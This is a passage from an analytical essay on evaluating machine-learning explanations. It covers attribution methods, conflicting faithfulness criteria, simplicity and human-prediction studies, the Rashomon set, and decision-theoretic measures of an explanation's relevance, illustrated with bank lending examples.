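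Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal attributions explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. The causal attributions also gave weight to the season, because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. To compute the causal attributions, the researchers had to assume that the season affects the weather.

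Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested marginal and conditional attributions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and then set each applicant's inputs to their averages one by one, starting with the input with the highest attribution. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. This test favours marginal attributions because it changes one input at a time as if the others would stay the same.

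The second task used real data on 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. In this task, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The model was sparse, so it tended to use one gene from each correlated group, and that gene could easily be one that didn't affect the response. Conditional attributions spread the credit across the group, which helps a biologist who is choosing genes to test.

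Marginal filling, however, can produce cases that never occur. Watson cites critics who point out that shuffling pregnancy status between patients forces a model to make predictions about pregnant men. These predictions are real outputs of the model, but readers may learn little from them about how it handles actual patients.

The choice between marginal and conditional filling matters little if the inputs are nearly independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent, which real inputs rarely are. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares their rankings of the inputs using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.80 to 0.82 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on Californian house prices. A tau of 0.5 means that a quarter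 of all pairs of inputs are in a different order in the two rankings.

Watson concludes that the two camps were answering different questions. He recommends marginal measures for auditing a model and conditional ones for learning about the system. The first recommendation seems right. The second is less clear, partly because "conditional" has two meanings. On Watson's formal definition, an input has conditional importance if it adds information about the outcome for someone who already knows all the other inputs. If degree and income always matched, neither would add anything to the other, so both would have zero importance on this definition, but conditional filling would give each half the credit.

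Neither version identifies causes by itself. Conditional filling gives Alice's degree 0.15 whether degrees raise incomes or family wealth leads to both degrees and higher incomes. Watson does say that discovery also requires a causal model of the system, and most of the information about causes has to come from that model. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) usefully suggest stating what zero importance would mean before choosing a method. It could mean that the model's output never changes with the input, that the input adds no information to the others, that the best possible predictions would be as good without it, or that intervening on it would not affect the outcome.

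### Error rates and follow-up questions

Watson also complains that popular methods rarely come with error rates. LIME and SHAP approximate the model near one data point by a weighted sum. If the model's output curves sharply there, a feature's weight can be positive, negative or zero depending on how wide an area the approximation covers, and the user gets no warning.

He borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard that passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if a false claim would probably have failed it. Suppose Bob changes the postcode in 20 randomly chosen files, sees no decision change, and concludes that the model ignores postcodes. If changing the postcode would alter 5% of decisions, he had a 36% chance of missing the effect, compared with 1% if he had tested 90 files.

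Watson's last complaint is that most methods give a finished explanation, whereas people usually come to understand something by asking follow-up questions. Jill may want to hear about genes and cells, while Jack wants to know which habits he could change.

The explanation game does better than LIME or SHAP on both counts, since Bob reports his error rate and Alice can keep asking what-if questions. It helps less with ambiguous fidelity, because even a perfect accuracy score would not establish why Jack is ill.

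### Criteria that disagree about the same model

Agreeing that the target is the model doesn't settle how to measure accuracy. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight existing criteria into a common form and prove that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The three are:

- Infidelity: treat the explanation's weights as predictions of how much the model's score will fall when the inputs change, and average the squared errors. Lower is better.
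- Sufficiency: keep only the features that the explanation picks out, and see how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness: remove those features and keep the rest, and see how far the score falls. Higher is better.

In their example, a model with four features has a score of 20 when all are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Each explanation gives every feature a weight and picks out the two with the highest weights.

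| Explanation | Weights | Features picked out | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the two features it selects produce a score of only 1 on their own. Explanation C predicts the effects of single removals badly. It has the highest comprehensiveness because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other, so removing one lowers the score by at most 2 points, while removing both lowers it by 19.

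This constructed example proves that the criteria can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do. Evidence from real models shows that even one criterion can be unstable. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied the deletion metric, which replaces the pixels an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's score drops. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what they replaced the pixels with.

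They also prove that the best method can change even for a model that is just a weighted sum. Suppose a bank's score is 3 points per year in a job plus 1 point per thousand euros saved, and an applicant has one year in her job and ten thousand euros saved. Replacing her years in the job with zero lowers her score by 3 points, and replacing her savings with zero lowers it by 10, so savings look more important. If we instead add the same amount of random noise to each input, the noise in job years moves the score three times as much as the noise in savings, so the job looks more important.

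Shanklin and colleagues think that the criteria conflict because a demand for faithfulness is incomplete unless it specifies what the explanation claims. A reader could take a list of two features to mean that those two are enough to produce the output, or that the output would change without them. Each reading needs its own test. So they advise evaluators to state what they take the explanation to claim, which altered inputs will test that claim and how they will combine the results, rather than look for one correct measure. Evaluators should then justify these choices by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

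When lenders in the United States deny credit, the law requires them to give the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing a refused applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in their scores among the factors, and naming those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualified, because the lender's notice is meant to show where the applicant fell short.

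Shanklin and colleagues find it harder to say what to do when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 points equally, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the borrowing would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one would lower the score fails in other cases. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one achieves nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't say which method to use, so following their advice narrows the options but sometimes leaves more than one.

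### Choosing an accuracy axis

The Pareto frontier depends on how accuracy is measured. Suppose explanations A, B and C are equally simple and equally relevant to Alice, but A scores best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. If Bob uses only one of these measures, the explanation that scores best on it dominates the other two. If he makes each measure a separate axis, all three explanations are on the frontier and the comparison eliminates none of them.

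The problem is milder for explanation models such as rule lists, whose outputs Bob can check directly against the target model's, but he still has to choose the test cases. In the lending example, the rule "people with degrees score 1" matches the model for 80% of real applicants. If Bob shuffles the incomes between files, it matches for only 50%, no better than "everyone scores 1". Bob can use the 80% figure to judge how well the rule will predict future applicants' scores, but the shuffled test shows that the rule has missed what the model uses.

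Accuracy is not fully independent of relevance, because the right measure of accuracy depends on what Alice wants to know. She should choose the measure before Bob computes any scores. Otherwise a self-interested Bob could try every measure and report the one on which his preferred explanation does best.

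## What makes an explanation simple, and does simplicity cost accuracy?

The easiest way to measure an explanation's simplicity is to count its parts, such as the rules in a list, the questions in a decision tree or the inputs in a weighted sum. A count is good enough for extreme cases. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) considers a model that combines 500 decision trees, each six questions deep. Each tree has up to 64 endpoints, with one rule per endpoint, so the whole model can have up to 32,000 rules, far more than anyone would read.

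Counts are less useful for comparing different kinds of explanation. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) tests simple stand-ins for random forests, models that combine the outputs of many trees. It counts splits in trees and coefficients in linear models, but acknowledges that limiting the number of splits or rules does not make the sizes fully comparable. A tree with four splits could be easier or harder to follow than a linear model with four coefficients.

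Counts can also mislead within one kind of explanation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) trained models to follow decision-tree rules of known depth, then checked how well the single most useful input could reproduce each rule. Deeper rules were harder to reproduce on average, but the paper concluded that depth alone does not capture how complex a rule is. For example, a bank's tree might use income, debts, job and postcode and still give the same decision as "approve if income is above 30,000" for 99% of applicants.

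Capacity measures such as the VC dimension describe a class of functions, so they are of little use for judging how simple any one explanation is. They can also differ sharply from a count of adjustable numbers. Rules of the form "approve if sin(*a* × income) is positive" have only one adjustable number, *a*, but their VC dimension is infinite. This is because, for any whole number *n*, we can find *n* incomes for which every pattern of approvals and refusals is given by some value of *a*.

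Description length is the number of symbols needed to write the explanation in an agreed language. It allows trees and sums to be compared on the same scale, and researchers also use it for features inside neural networks. But the length depends on the language chosen, and a short explanation can be hard to use. "Approve if the application number is prime" is short, but Alice would struggle to apply it to an eight-digit number.

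Another possible measure of simplicity is how much computation an explanation takes, and this too can give different results from size. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that several kinds of explanation become quick to compute when an ensemble contains only a few decision trees, but not when it contains only a few linear models.

All these measures are proxies for whether a reader will understand an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes brevity as one of the most common proxies and holds that only tests with people can measure understanding itself.

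### Scoring simplicity by the asker's errors

Watson and Floridi score an explanation's complexity as Alice's error rate when she predicts its outputs, rather than using a stand-in. They doubt that simplicity exists independently of a mind, and argue that even if it did, it would be no use to Alice if she understood a "less simple" explanation better. Other researchers study a closely related property called simulatability, or how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which a person predicts the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which she sees one case and predicts the output if the input changed.

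This measure can rank algorithms in the opposite order to a count. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) points out that you can probably guess whether a large language model will classify a post as political, although the model has hundreds of billions of parameters. In the experiment, 1,250 people each saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being told how it worked, and predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did best when the algorithm used a single, familiar concept and applied it as they would. If any of these conditions failed, their accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms that only counted certain words.

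Watson and Floridi's measure captures something that counting misses, but it also has problems. Suppose a bank refuses 96% of applicants and Bob's explanation is "everyone is refused". Alice can predict this explanation perfectly, so its complexity is zero, and its inaccuracy is only 4%. Both scores are within the 5% limits Alice set in the digit example. The explanation fails Woodward's third condition because it never gives a different outcome, but none of the game's three scores measures that. Only a poor relevance score could rule it out.

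The explanation "everyone is refused" deserves its perfect score for simplicity, but an explanation that refuses 99% of applicants and uses a forty-condition rule to accept the other 1% would not deserve one. Alice could ignore the rule, always answer "refused", and be wrong 1% of the time. Her error rate would be lower than the 4% she had with the three-rule list in the digit example, even though she hadn't understood any of the forty conditions.

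Bob could fix this by testing her on equal numbers of cases that the explanation approves and refuses, which would raise her error to 50%. He could also test "everyone is refused" on equal numbers of applicants whom the bank approved and refused, which would raise its inaccuracy to 50%. But the two scores would then come from different mixes of applicants, so Bob could no longer use them to set a limit on her error about the bank's model.

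The complexity score also depends on how many questions Alice has asked. After five questions, she might make 10% errors on a weighted sum and 20% on a rule list. After fifty, she might make 8% on the weighted sum and 1% on the rule list. Watson and Floridi let her stop when she feels ready, so the explanation that ranks as simpler would depend on her patience. Bob should fix the number of questions in advance or report her error at several points.

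Watson and Floridi accept that what is simple for one person may be complex for another. This isn't a problem when Bob only has to explain a prediction to Alice. But a regulator who has to approve a single explanation for thousands of applicants must decide whose errors to count, and an average could hide a large group who understood nothing.

### What people can predict

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of a rule set make it hard to use. They wrote rule sets by hand to explain a supposed system's recommendations of recipes or medicines for invented aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing an input would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed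 the practice questions and did not take too long.

The researchers varied the length of the rule sets, how often the same input appeared, and the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Sometimes they gave each concept a name and a definition, and sometimes they wrote it out in full wherever it was needed. These are their estimates of the effect on response time:

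| Change to the rule set | Extra seconds, recipes | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of each input | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects for both recipes and medicines. Extra lines and output terms had significant effects for only one of the two, and repetition for neither. Defining a repeated phrase once usually makes a text shorter, but here it slowed readers down, so a shorter description is not always easier to use. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

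None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which they think is why the difficulty showed up in response times. Watson and Floridi's score is based only on errors, so all these rule sets would have scored as about equally simple. Bob would have to time Alice or give her a deadline to detect the differences.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to guess what a model would predict for the prices of New York apartments. In the first experiment, 998 people saw a model that used either two features or eight, and either saw its weights or did not. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed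 best. People who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with those who saw no weights at all, and the same thing happened in a second experiment with new participants. (Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting one of the model's large mistakes, though that is a question about decisions.)

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested explanations that are only partly right. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A line's class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap was supposed to highlight that stretch. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was in the right place. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more. The four groups got 69%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% right, respectively,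 while guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but nobody in the last two scored above 75%.

In the group with perfect heatmaps, some people scored very well and others did no better than chance, so few scored near the average of 69%. Only 14 of the 51 could name the right pattern afterwards, and 31 named a wrong one. Baer and colleagues also found people who predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so Alice can have a low error rate without having grasped the rule.

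Participants in this experiment had to predict the AI's output, so their errors combined the heatmap's faults with their own. The experiment therefore measured something slightly different from Watson and Floridi's complexity score. Only the results from the group with perfect heatmaps show fairly clearly how hard the explanation was to use.

The best form of explanation seems to depend on the data. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict a neural network's classifications of wines or mushrooms using weights, a decision tree or both. Weights helped most for wine, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most for mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear. People found the tree much harder to use from memory than with it in view, so it matters whether Alice can see the explanation while Bob tests her.

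When a language model explains its own answers, people's confidence may grow more than their ability to predict what it will say. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would answer a follow-up question. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. Bob therefore can't find out whether Alice understands just by asking her, and if he tests her, the result can depend on which questions he chooses.

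Software can't easily replace the human reader either. In the same study, a language model playing the reader gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time.

### Readable models and the Rashomon set

People often say that interpretability reduces accuracy, which can mean two things. A bank that insists on a readable model may predict loan defaults less accurately than one that does not. A short explanation of an existing model may also misdescribe that model.

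Rudin disputes that readable models have to predict less well. She argues that the evidence for this is anecdotal and that companies have an interest in keeping their models secret. Her argument relies on the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 and named it after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If $L(h)$ is the error of a model *h* and $h^*$ is the best model available, the set is

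$$\mathcal{H}_A = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

where *ε* is the extra error you are willing to accept. As Fazelpour (2024) explains in *Disciplining Deliberation*, requiring a readable model has a real cost in accuracy only if no readable model is in this set.

Rudin thinks a large Rashomon set should contain at least one readable model. To see why size helps, suppose one model in a thousand is in the set and there are 5,000 readable models. If the readable models were a random sample of all models, the chance that at least one was in the set would be over 99%. But they are not, and if the outcome depends on thousands of pixels in combination, all the short rule lists may predict poorly.

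Watson and Floridi first reply that nothing guarantees a readable model in the Rashomon set. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm does best on every problem. This is true, but it is a weak objection to Rudin's argument. The theorem covers all possible problems, including ones in which past data don't help predict future cases, and as Watson and Floridi admit, it applies equally to black boxes. Rudin can still be right about most loan and bail decisions without a guarantee.

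Their second reply is that companies would use intellectual property law to hide readable models too, so outsiders would still have to treat them as black boxes. This is a better argument for developing tools like Bob's, but it is about access, not accuracy. Rudin can also partly answer it, because if the bank's secret model is a list of three rules, Bob might recover those exact rules by querying the model, and his explanation would be both short and perfectly accurate.

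The evidence is mixed on how often a readable model is as accurate as a less readable one. Rudin gives examples of readable models that match or beat the alternatives, but *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* reports that ensembles are significantly more accurate than single trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) finds a trade-off even among readable models, because giving a linear model extra terms for curves and combinations improved its accuracy but made it much longer. The same benchmark found that a method designed to find very small trees took up to a hundred times as long to run as an ordinary one. For some tasks, such as writing text, the gap is clear because no short list of rules comes close to a modern language model.

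### When requiring a readable model costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both sides can find examples. They don't define "readable". They only assume that someone has marked some of the available models as readable, without looking at the training data, and that the learner picks whichever permitted model makes the fewest errors on those data. The chosen model's expected error on new cases then has two parts:

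- Approximation error is the error of the best permitted model. Requiring readability can't reduce it, because the best readable model was already available before.
- Estimation error is the extra error from picking the wrong model because the data are limited. Requiring readability can reduce it, because a smaller class gives the learner fewer ways to fit accidents in the data.

Whether readability costs accuracy depends on which of these changes more. Here is an invented example for a bank:

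| | Approximation error | Total error with 500 past borrowers | Total error with 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model | 5% | 5% + 9% = 14% | 5% + 0.3% = 5.3% |
| Readable models only | 8% | 8% + 3% = 11% | 8% + 0.1% = 8.1% |

Requiring a readable model makes the bank's predictions more accurate when it has data on 500 borrowers, but less accurate when it has data on 500,000. Dziugaite and colleagues use the VC dimension to describe how much data is enough for the requirement to stop helping. Estimation error is at most roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. Once the examples far outnumber the VC dimension of the full class of models, restricting the class therefore reduces estimation error very little.

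An exception arises when the larger class contains a nearly perfect model. Its estimation error can then shrink in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the number of examples, rather than to the square root of that ratio. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and the full class has dimension 100 and contains such a model, while the readable class has dimension 10 and does not. Ignoring constants, the estimation error is about 100/10,000 = 1% for the full class and √(10/10,000) ≈ 3% for the readable one, which also has the larger approximation error.

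Requiring readability can also increase computing time, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues use a textbook example about rules with three alternatives, such as "approve if the applicant has low debts and a steady job, or owns a home and has savings, or has a guarantor and a high income". Even if some rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no fast algorithm can always find one, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems.

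But any such rule is equivalent to a list of requirements, each combining one condition from each alternative, such as "low debts or owns a home or has a guarantor" and "low debts or owns a home or has a high income". This example gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 requirements, and an applicant must meet them all. A computer can learn such a list quickly by starting with every possible requirement and deleting each one that some approved applicant fails. With 20 yes/no inputs there are 40 possible conditions, counting each input and its opposite, so the computer starts with 40³ = 64,000 requirements. The remaining list may predict very well but still be too long to read.

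The model leaves out some of what matters to Alice. It treats readability as all or nothing, and it does not cover explanations of single predictions.

### Why the second trade-off remains

Suppose Rudin is right and the bank could have used a readable model that predicts defaults just as well. That model would be a good replacement for the bank's but could still be a bad explanation of it. If each model is right about 90% of borrowers, they may make different mistakes and disagree about as many as 20%. If Alice is one of those 20%, the readable model would have approved her, so its rules can't explain why the bank refused her.

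The bank could use the readable model from now on, and future applicants could read the actual rules. This does not help people the old model has already refused, or anyone dealing with a company that keeps its black box. They still face the trade-off between a short explanation and a faithful one. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) recommends judging an explanation method by the whole range of such trade-offs it offers, because a single one is little guide to the rest.

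A longer explanation is not always more faithful. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, one method sometimes produced large models that still matched the forest's predictions poorly. The paper recommends the simplest stable model that does not perform meaningfully worse than the more flexible ones.

One trade-off can also exist without the other. Many post-hoc methods work on any model, so, as Fazelpour notes, using them doesn't reduce predictive accuracy, although the explanations may be unreliable. The two trade-offs become linked if the bank decides to use only models that a short explanation can closely match. Dziugaite and colleagues count this requirement as one way to define "readable", and the bank could then search its Rashomon set for the model that is easiest to explain.

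Even a readable model may need a shorter explanation. A weighted sum of eight features is readable by most definitions, but in experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's outputs than people who saw none. A bank with a readable model of thirty rules would still have to choose between explaining a decision with all thirty and using three that are sometimes wrong.

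## How can relevance to the person asking be measured?

Two explanations can be equally accurate and simple, but one may be much more useful to the person who asked. Watson and Floridi illustrate this with a bank that lends only to applicants who are white or wealthy. Alice, who is poor and Black, applies for a loan, and the bank refuses her. When she asks why, the bank cites her finances. This is true, but citing her race would be just as true. Alice is deciding whether to sue, and in this example the law protects people from discrimination by race but not by wealth, so the explanation that cites her race is more useful to her.

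Watson and Floridi call it counterfactual eclipse when an accurate, simple explanation draws attention to facts that don't help the asker and away from facts that would. Murdoch and colleagues also use relevancy as a criterion, but Watson and Floridi give a formula for it.

### The bank's two reasons

Here is how each explanation does as a rule for predicting the bank's decisions:

| Applicant | Bank's decision | Rule about wealth | Rule about race |
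|---|---|---|---|
| White and wealthy | Lends | Lends | Lends |
| White and poor | Lends | Refuses (wrong) | Lends |
| Black and wealthy | Lends | Lends | Refuses (wrong) |
| Black and poor | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Each rule is wrong for one of the four groups, so if the groups are the same size, both have an inaccuracy of 25%. Alice can learn either rule perfectly, so both have a complexity of zero.

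Her utilities depend on what caused the refusal:

| | Wealth was the cause | Race was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | −1 | 5 |
| Don't sue | 0 | 0 |

She initially gives each cause a probability of 50%. Watson and Floridi stipulate that each explanation makes her 90% confident in the cause it names. After the wealth explanation, suing has an expected utility of 0.9(−1) + 0.1(5) = −0.4, so she does better not to sue, which has a utility of 0. After the race explanation, suing has an expected utility of 0.1(−1) + 0.9(5) = 4.4.

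The relevance scores are therefore 0 for wealth and 4.4 for race. Since the explanations tie on accuracy and simplicity, the race explanation Pareto-dominates the wealth explanation. Watson and Floridi argue that if evaluators ignore relevance, a bank can hide a racist policy whenever the Black applicants it refuses also fall short in some other way. They wrote that no method then in use explicitly took the user's interests into account.

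### Does the example need a relevance score?

Watson and Floridi do not test the example further, but some simple checks show that it is weaker than it looks.

Alice treats wealth and race as rival hypotheses, with probabilities that add up to 100%. But on the interventionist definition both were causes, because the bank would have lent to her if she had been either wealthy or white. For her lawsuit, she needs to know whether race made a difference, and it did.

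Bob could also give Alice the bank's full rule, "white or wealthy". It has no errors, and she could learn it about as easily as the other two explanations. She would then know for certain that her race made a difference, so suing would be worth 5. The full rule dominates both explanations in the example, and Bob could have picked it on accuracy alone.

Even if Alice hears only the wealth explanation, she shouldn't be 90% confident that race played no part. In the game, Bob reports each explanation's error rate, and Alice treats that rate as evidence. If she knows that the bank looks only at wealth and race, a wealth rule that is wrong a quarter of the time shows that race affects some decisions. To find out whether race affected hers, she only has to ask what would happen to a poor white applicant.

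The tie in accuracy also depends on the four groups being the same size. If 30% of applicants are white and poor and 5% are Black and wealthy, the wealth rule is wrong for 30% of applicants and the race rule for only 5%. If we swap those percentages, the wealth rule is more accurate, and the race explanation no longer dominates it.

The case for a relevance score is stronger when the full rule is too long to use. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who meets at least one of ten conditions, one of which is being white. Alice meets none of them, and she can only take in three. If each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others, then every rule that lists three of the ten is wrong for 12.4% of applicants. Bob can choose three conditions to tell her in 120 ways. Only 36 of these include race, and accuracy and length give him no reason to prefer them.

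### A score that rewards good news

Even if relevance should have its own score, Watson and Floridi's formula is a poor way to calculate it. They score an explanation by the expected utility of Alice's best action after she hears it. Before she hears any explanation, suing has an expected utility of 0.5(−1) + 0.5(5) = 2.0. The wealth explanation scores 0, which is worse than no explanation. Yet given her new beliefs, it has helped her avoid a case with an expected utility of −0.4. The race explanation scores 4.4, although she would have sued without it.

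So good news scores higher, whether or not it helps Alice choose. The umbrella example has the same problem, because the useful "dry" forecast would score −0.2, while no forecast would score 0.

This is unfair to an honest bank. If a second bank lends on wealth alone, the wealth explanation is completely accurate and may keep Alice from bringing a case she would lose, but its relevance is still 0. If she had set a minimum relevance of 1, the wealth explanation would fail, while one too vague to change her beliefs would pass with a score of 2.0. The race explanation would now be wrong for half of all applicants. But if it still made her 90% confident, it would score 4.4 and stay on the Pareto frontier, because the accurate explanation scores lower on relevance. A sensible limit on error would exclude the race explanation despite its relevance score.

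Linguists had already studied measures like this one, as part of theories about what makes an answer relevant to a question. Van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems*, compares two ways to score a message *m*:

$$UV(m) = \max_a EU(a \mid m) - \max_a EU(a)$$

$$VSI(m) = \max_a EU(a \mid m) - EU(a_0 \mid m)$$

The first, the utility value, is the change in the asker's best expected utility. It ranks messages in the same order as Watson and Floridi's score because it subtracts the same number from each message's score (2.0 in Alice's case). The second, the value of sample information, uses only her new beliefs to compare her best action with *a*₀, the action she would have taken without the message.

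| Message | Watson and Floridi's score | Utility value | Value of sample information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wealth | 0 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| Race | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

The value of sample information reverses the ranking of the two explanations. Benz objects to the utility value in *On Relevance Scale Approaches* for much the same reason as above. An expert who tried to maximise it would have to raise the asker's expectations as far as possible, which is bound to produce misleading answers. Neither linguist was writing about machine learning, but the objection applies equally to Watson and Floridi's score.

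The utility value has some merit. *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems* points out that information can seem relevant when it only strengthens a choice someone has already made, but the value of sample information for such a message is zero. A zero does seem odd for the race explanation.

But the value is zero partly because Alice has only two options. Suppose she could also hire an expensive lawyer, with a utility of −3 if wealth was the cause and 6 if race was. At 50% confidence in race, this option has an expected utility of 1.5, so she would choose the ordinary lawsuit. At 90% confidence, it has an expected utility of 5.1, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary lawsuit, so the race explanation changes her choice and is worth 0.7. People who want confirmation often also have to decide how much to spend or risk.

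### Judging a way of explaining

Alice may also want to know whether to ask for an explanation at all. She can use the value of information, which averages over the messages she might get. She can't use either single-message score, because she doesn't yet know what Bob will tell her.

If she again has only her two original options and thinks the two messages are equally likely, her average expected utility after hearing one is 0.5(0) + 0.5(4.4) = 2.2. Without a message it is 2.0, so an explanation is worth 0.2 to her. If the time or fees needed to get one would reduce her utility by more than 0.2, she should sue without asking.

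The utility values of the two messages, −2.0 and 2.4, also average 0.2, as do their values of sample information, 0.4 and 0. Van Rooy (2003), in *Quality and Quantity of Information Exchange*, notes that these averages are equal in general, and that they can't be negative even though the utility value of a single message can be.

The value of information is therefore good for comparing explainers, or policies for explaining. For example, if a bank always cites finances, whatever its model does, its policy has no value to anyone who knows about it. But Bob can't use the measure to choose which message to send once he has examined the model.

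It can also mislead Alice if she is wrong about how Bob chooses his messages. Van Rooy discusses a decision with three equally likely states. Acting has a utility of 3 in the second state and −2 in the other two, and doing nothing has a utility of 0 in every state. An adviser who wants the asker to act says "first or second" in the first state, "second" in the second, and "second or third" in the third.

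All three messages are true. If she takes them at face value, she expects acting to be worth 0.5, 3 and 0.5, so each message has a positive score on both single-message measures. She therefore acts every time and loses a third of a point on average, when she could have ignored the adviser and lost nothing. If she knew his strategy, she could work out the exact state from each message and act only in the second state.

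The guarantee that information has no negative value on average also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the asker learns. In another of van Rooy's examples, two players take turns to guess the colour of a card. If their guesses match, each wins €1. If not, the player who is right wins €3 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player guesses the opposite of the first, and each wins €1.50 on average. If someone openly tells the first player the colour, the second copies the first player's guess and each wins only €1. Similarly, an explanation could be worth less to Alice if the bank knows she has it and prepares a stronger defence.

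### Scoring a message by what Bob knows

Benz argues that a cooperative expert should judge a message by his own knowledge, because he usually knows more than the person asking. He should predict what she will do when she hears it, then work out how well that action is likely to turn out.

In his example, a visitor to Amsterdam wants an Italian newspaper during a strike that has disrupted deliveries. She thinks the station is slightly more likely to have one than a place called the Palace. The expert has learned that the Palace received British newspapers, which gives no information about whether it received Italian ones. The expert could truthfully tell her that the Palace received "foreign newspapers".

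Suppose, with invented numbers, that she estimates her chance of finding a newspaper at 50% at the station and 45% at the Palace, and that the message "foreign newspapers" raises her estimate for the Palace to 80%. If finding a newspaper is worth 1 to her, the message scores 0.3 on both the utility value and the value of sample information. But the expert knows that the chance at the Palace is still 45%, so his message would send her to the worse place.

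Benz also considers measures of relevance that depend only on the asker's beliefs, options and preferences, and that meet three conditions, one of which is that a more informative message is never less relevant. He proves that for every such measure there are cases in which all the top-scoring messages are misleading, so replacing one of these formulas with another does not solve the problem.

On Benz's approach, the wealth explanation gets different scores for the two banks, assuming again that it persuades Alice not to sue:

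| Message | Bank that lends to white or wealthy applicants | Bank that lends on wealth alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (she sues) | 5 | −1 |
| Wealth (she doesn't sue) | 0 | 0 |

With both banks, the explanation leads Alice not to pursue her case. This is worse for her than no explanation with the first bank, where she would win, and better with the second, where she would lose. Watson and Floridi's score is 0 for both banks because it depends on what Alice believes, not on what Bob has found out.

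This approach suits the explanation game fairly well. Benz assumes an expert who shares the asker's goals and knows everything she knows, and Bob roughly fits that description. He can also find out whether race made a difference by querying the bank's model, if race is one of its inputs.

With only two options, Benz's approach can't distinguish the race explanation from silence at the first bank, because Alice sues either way and gets 5. If she can also hire the expensive lawyer, the race explanation leads her to do so and scores 6, while silence still scores 5.

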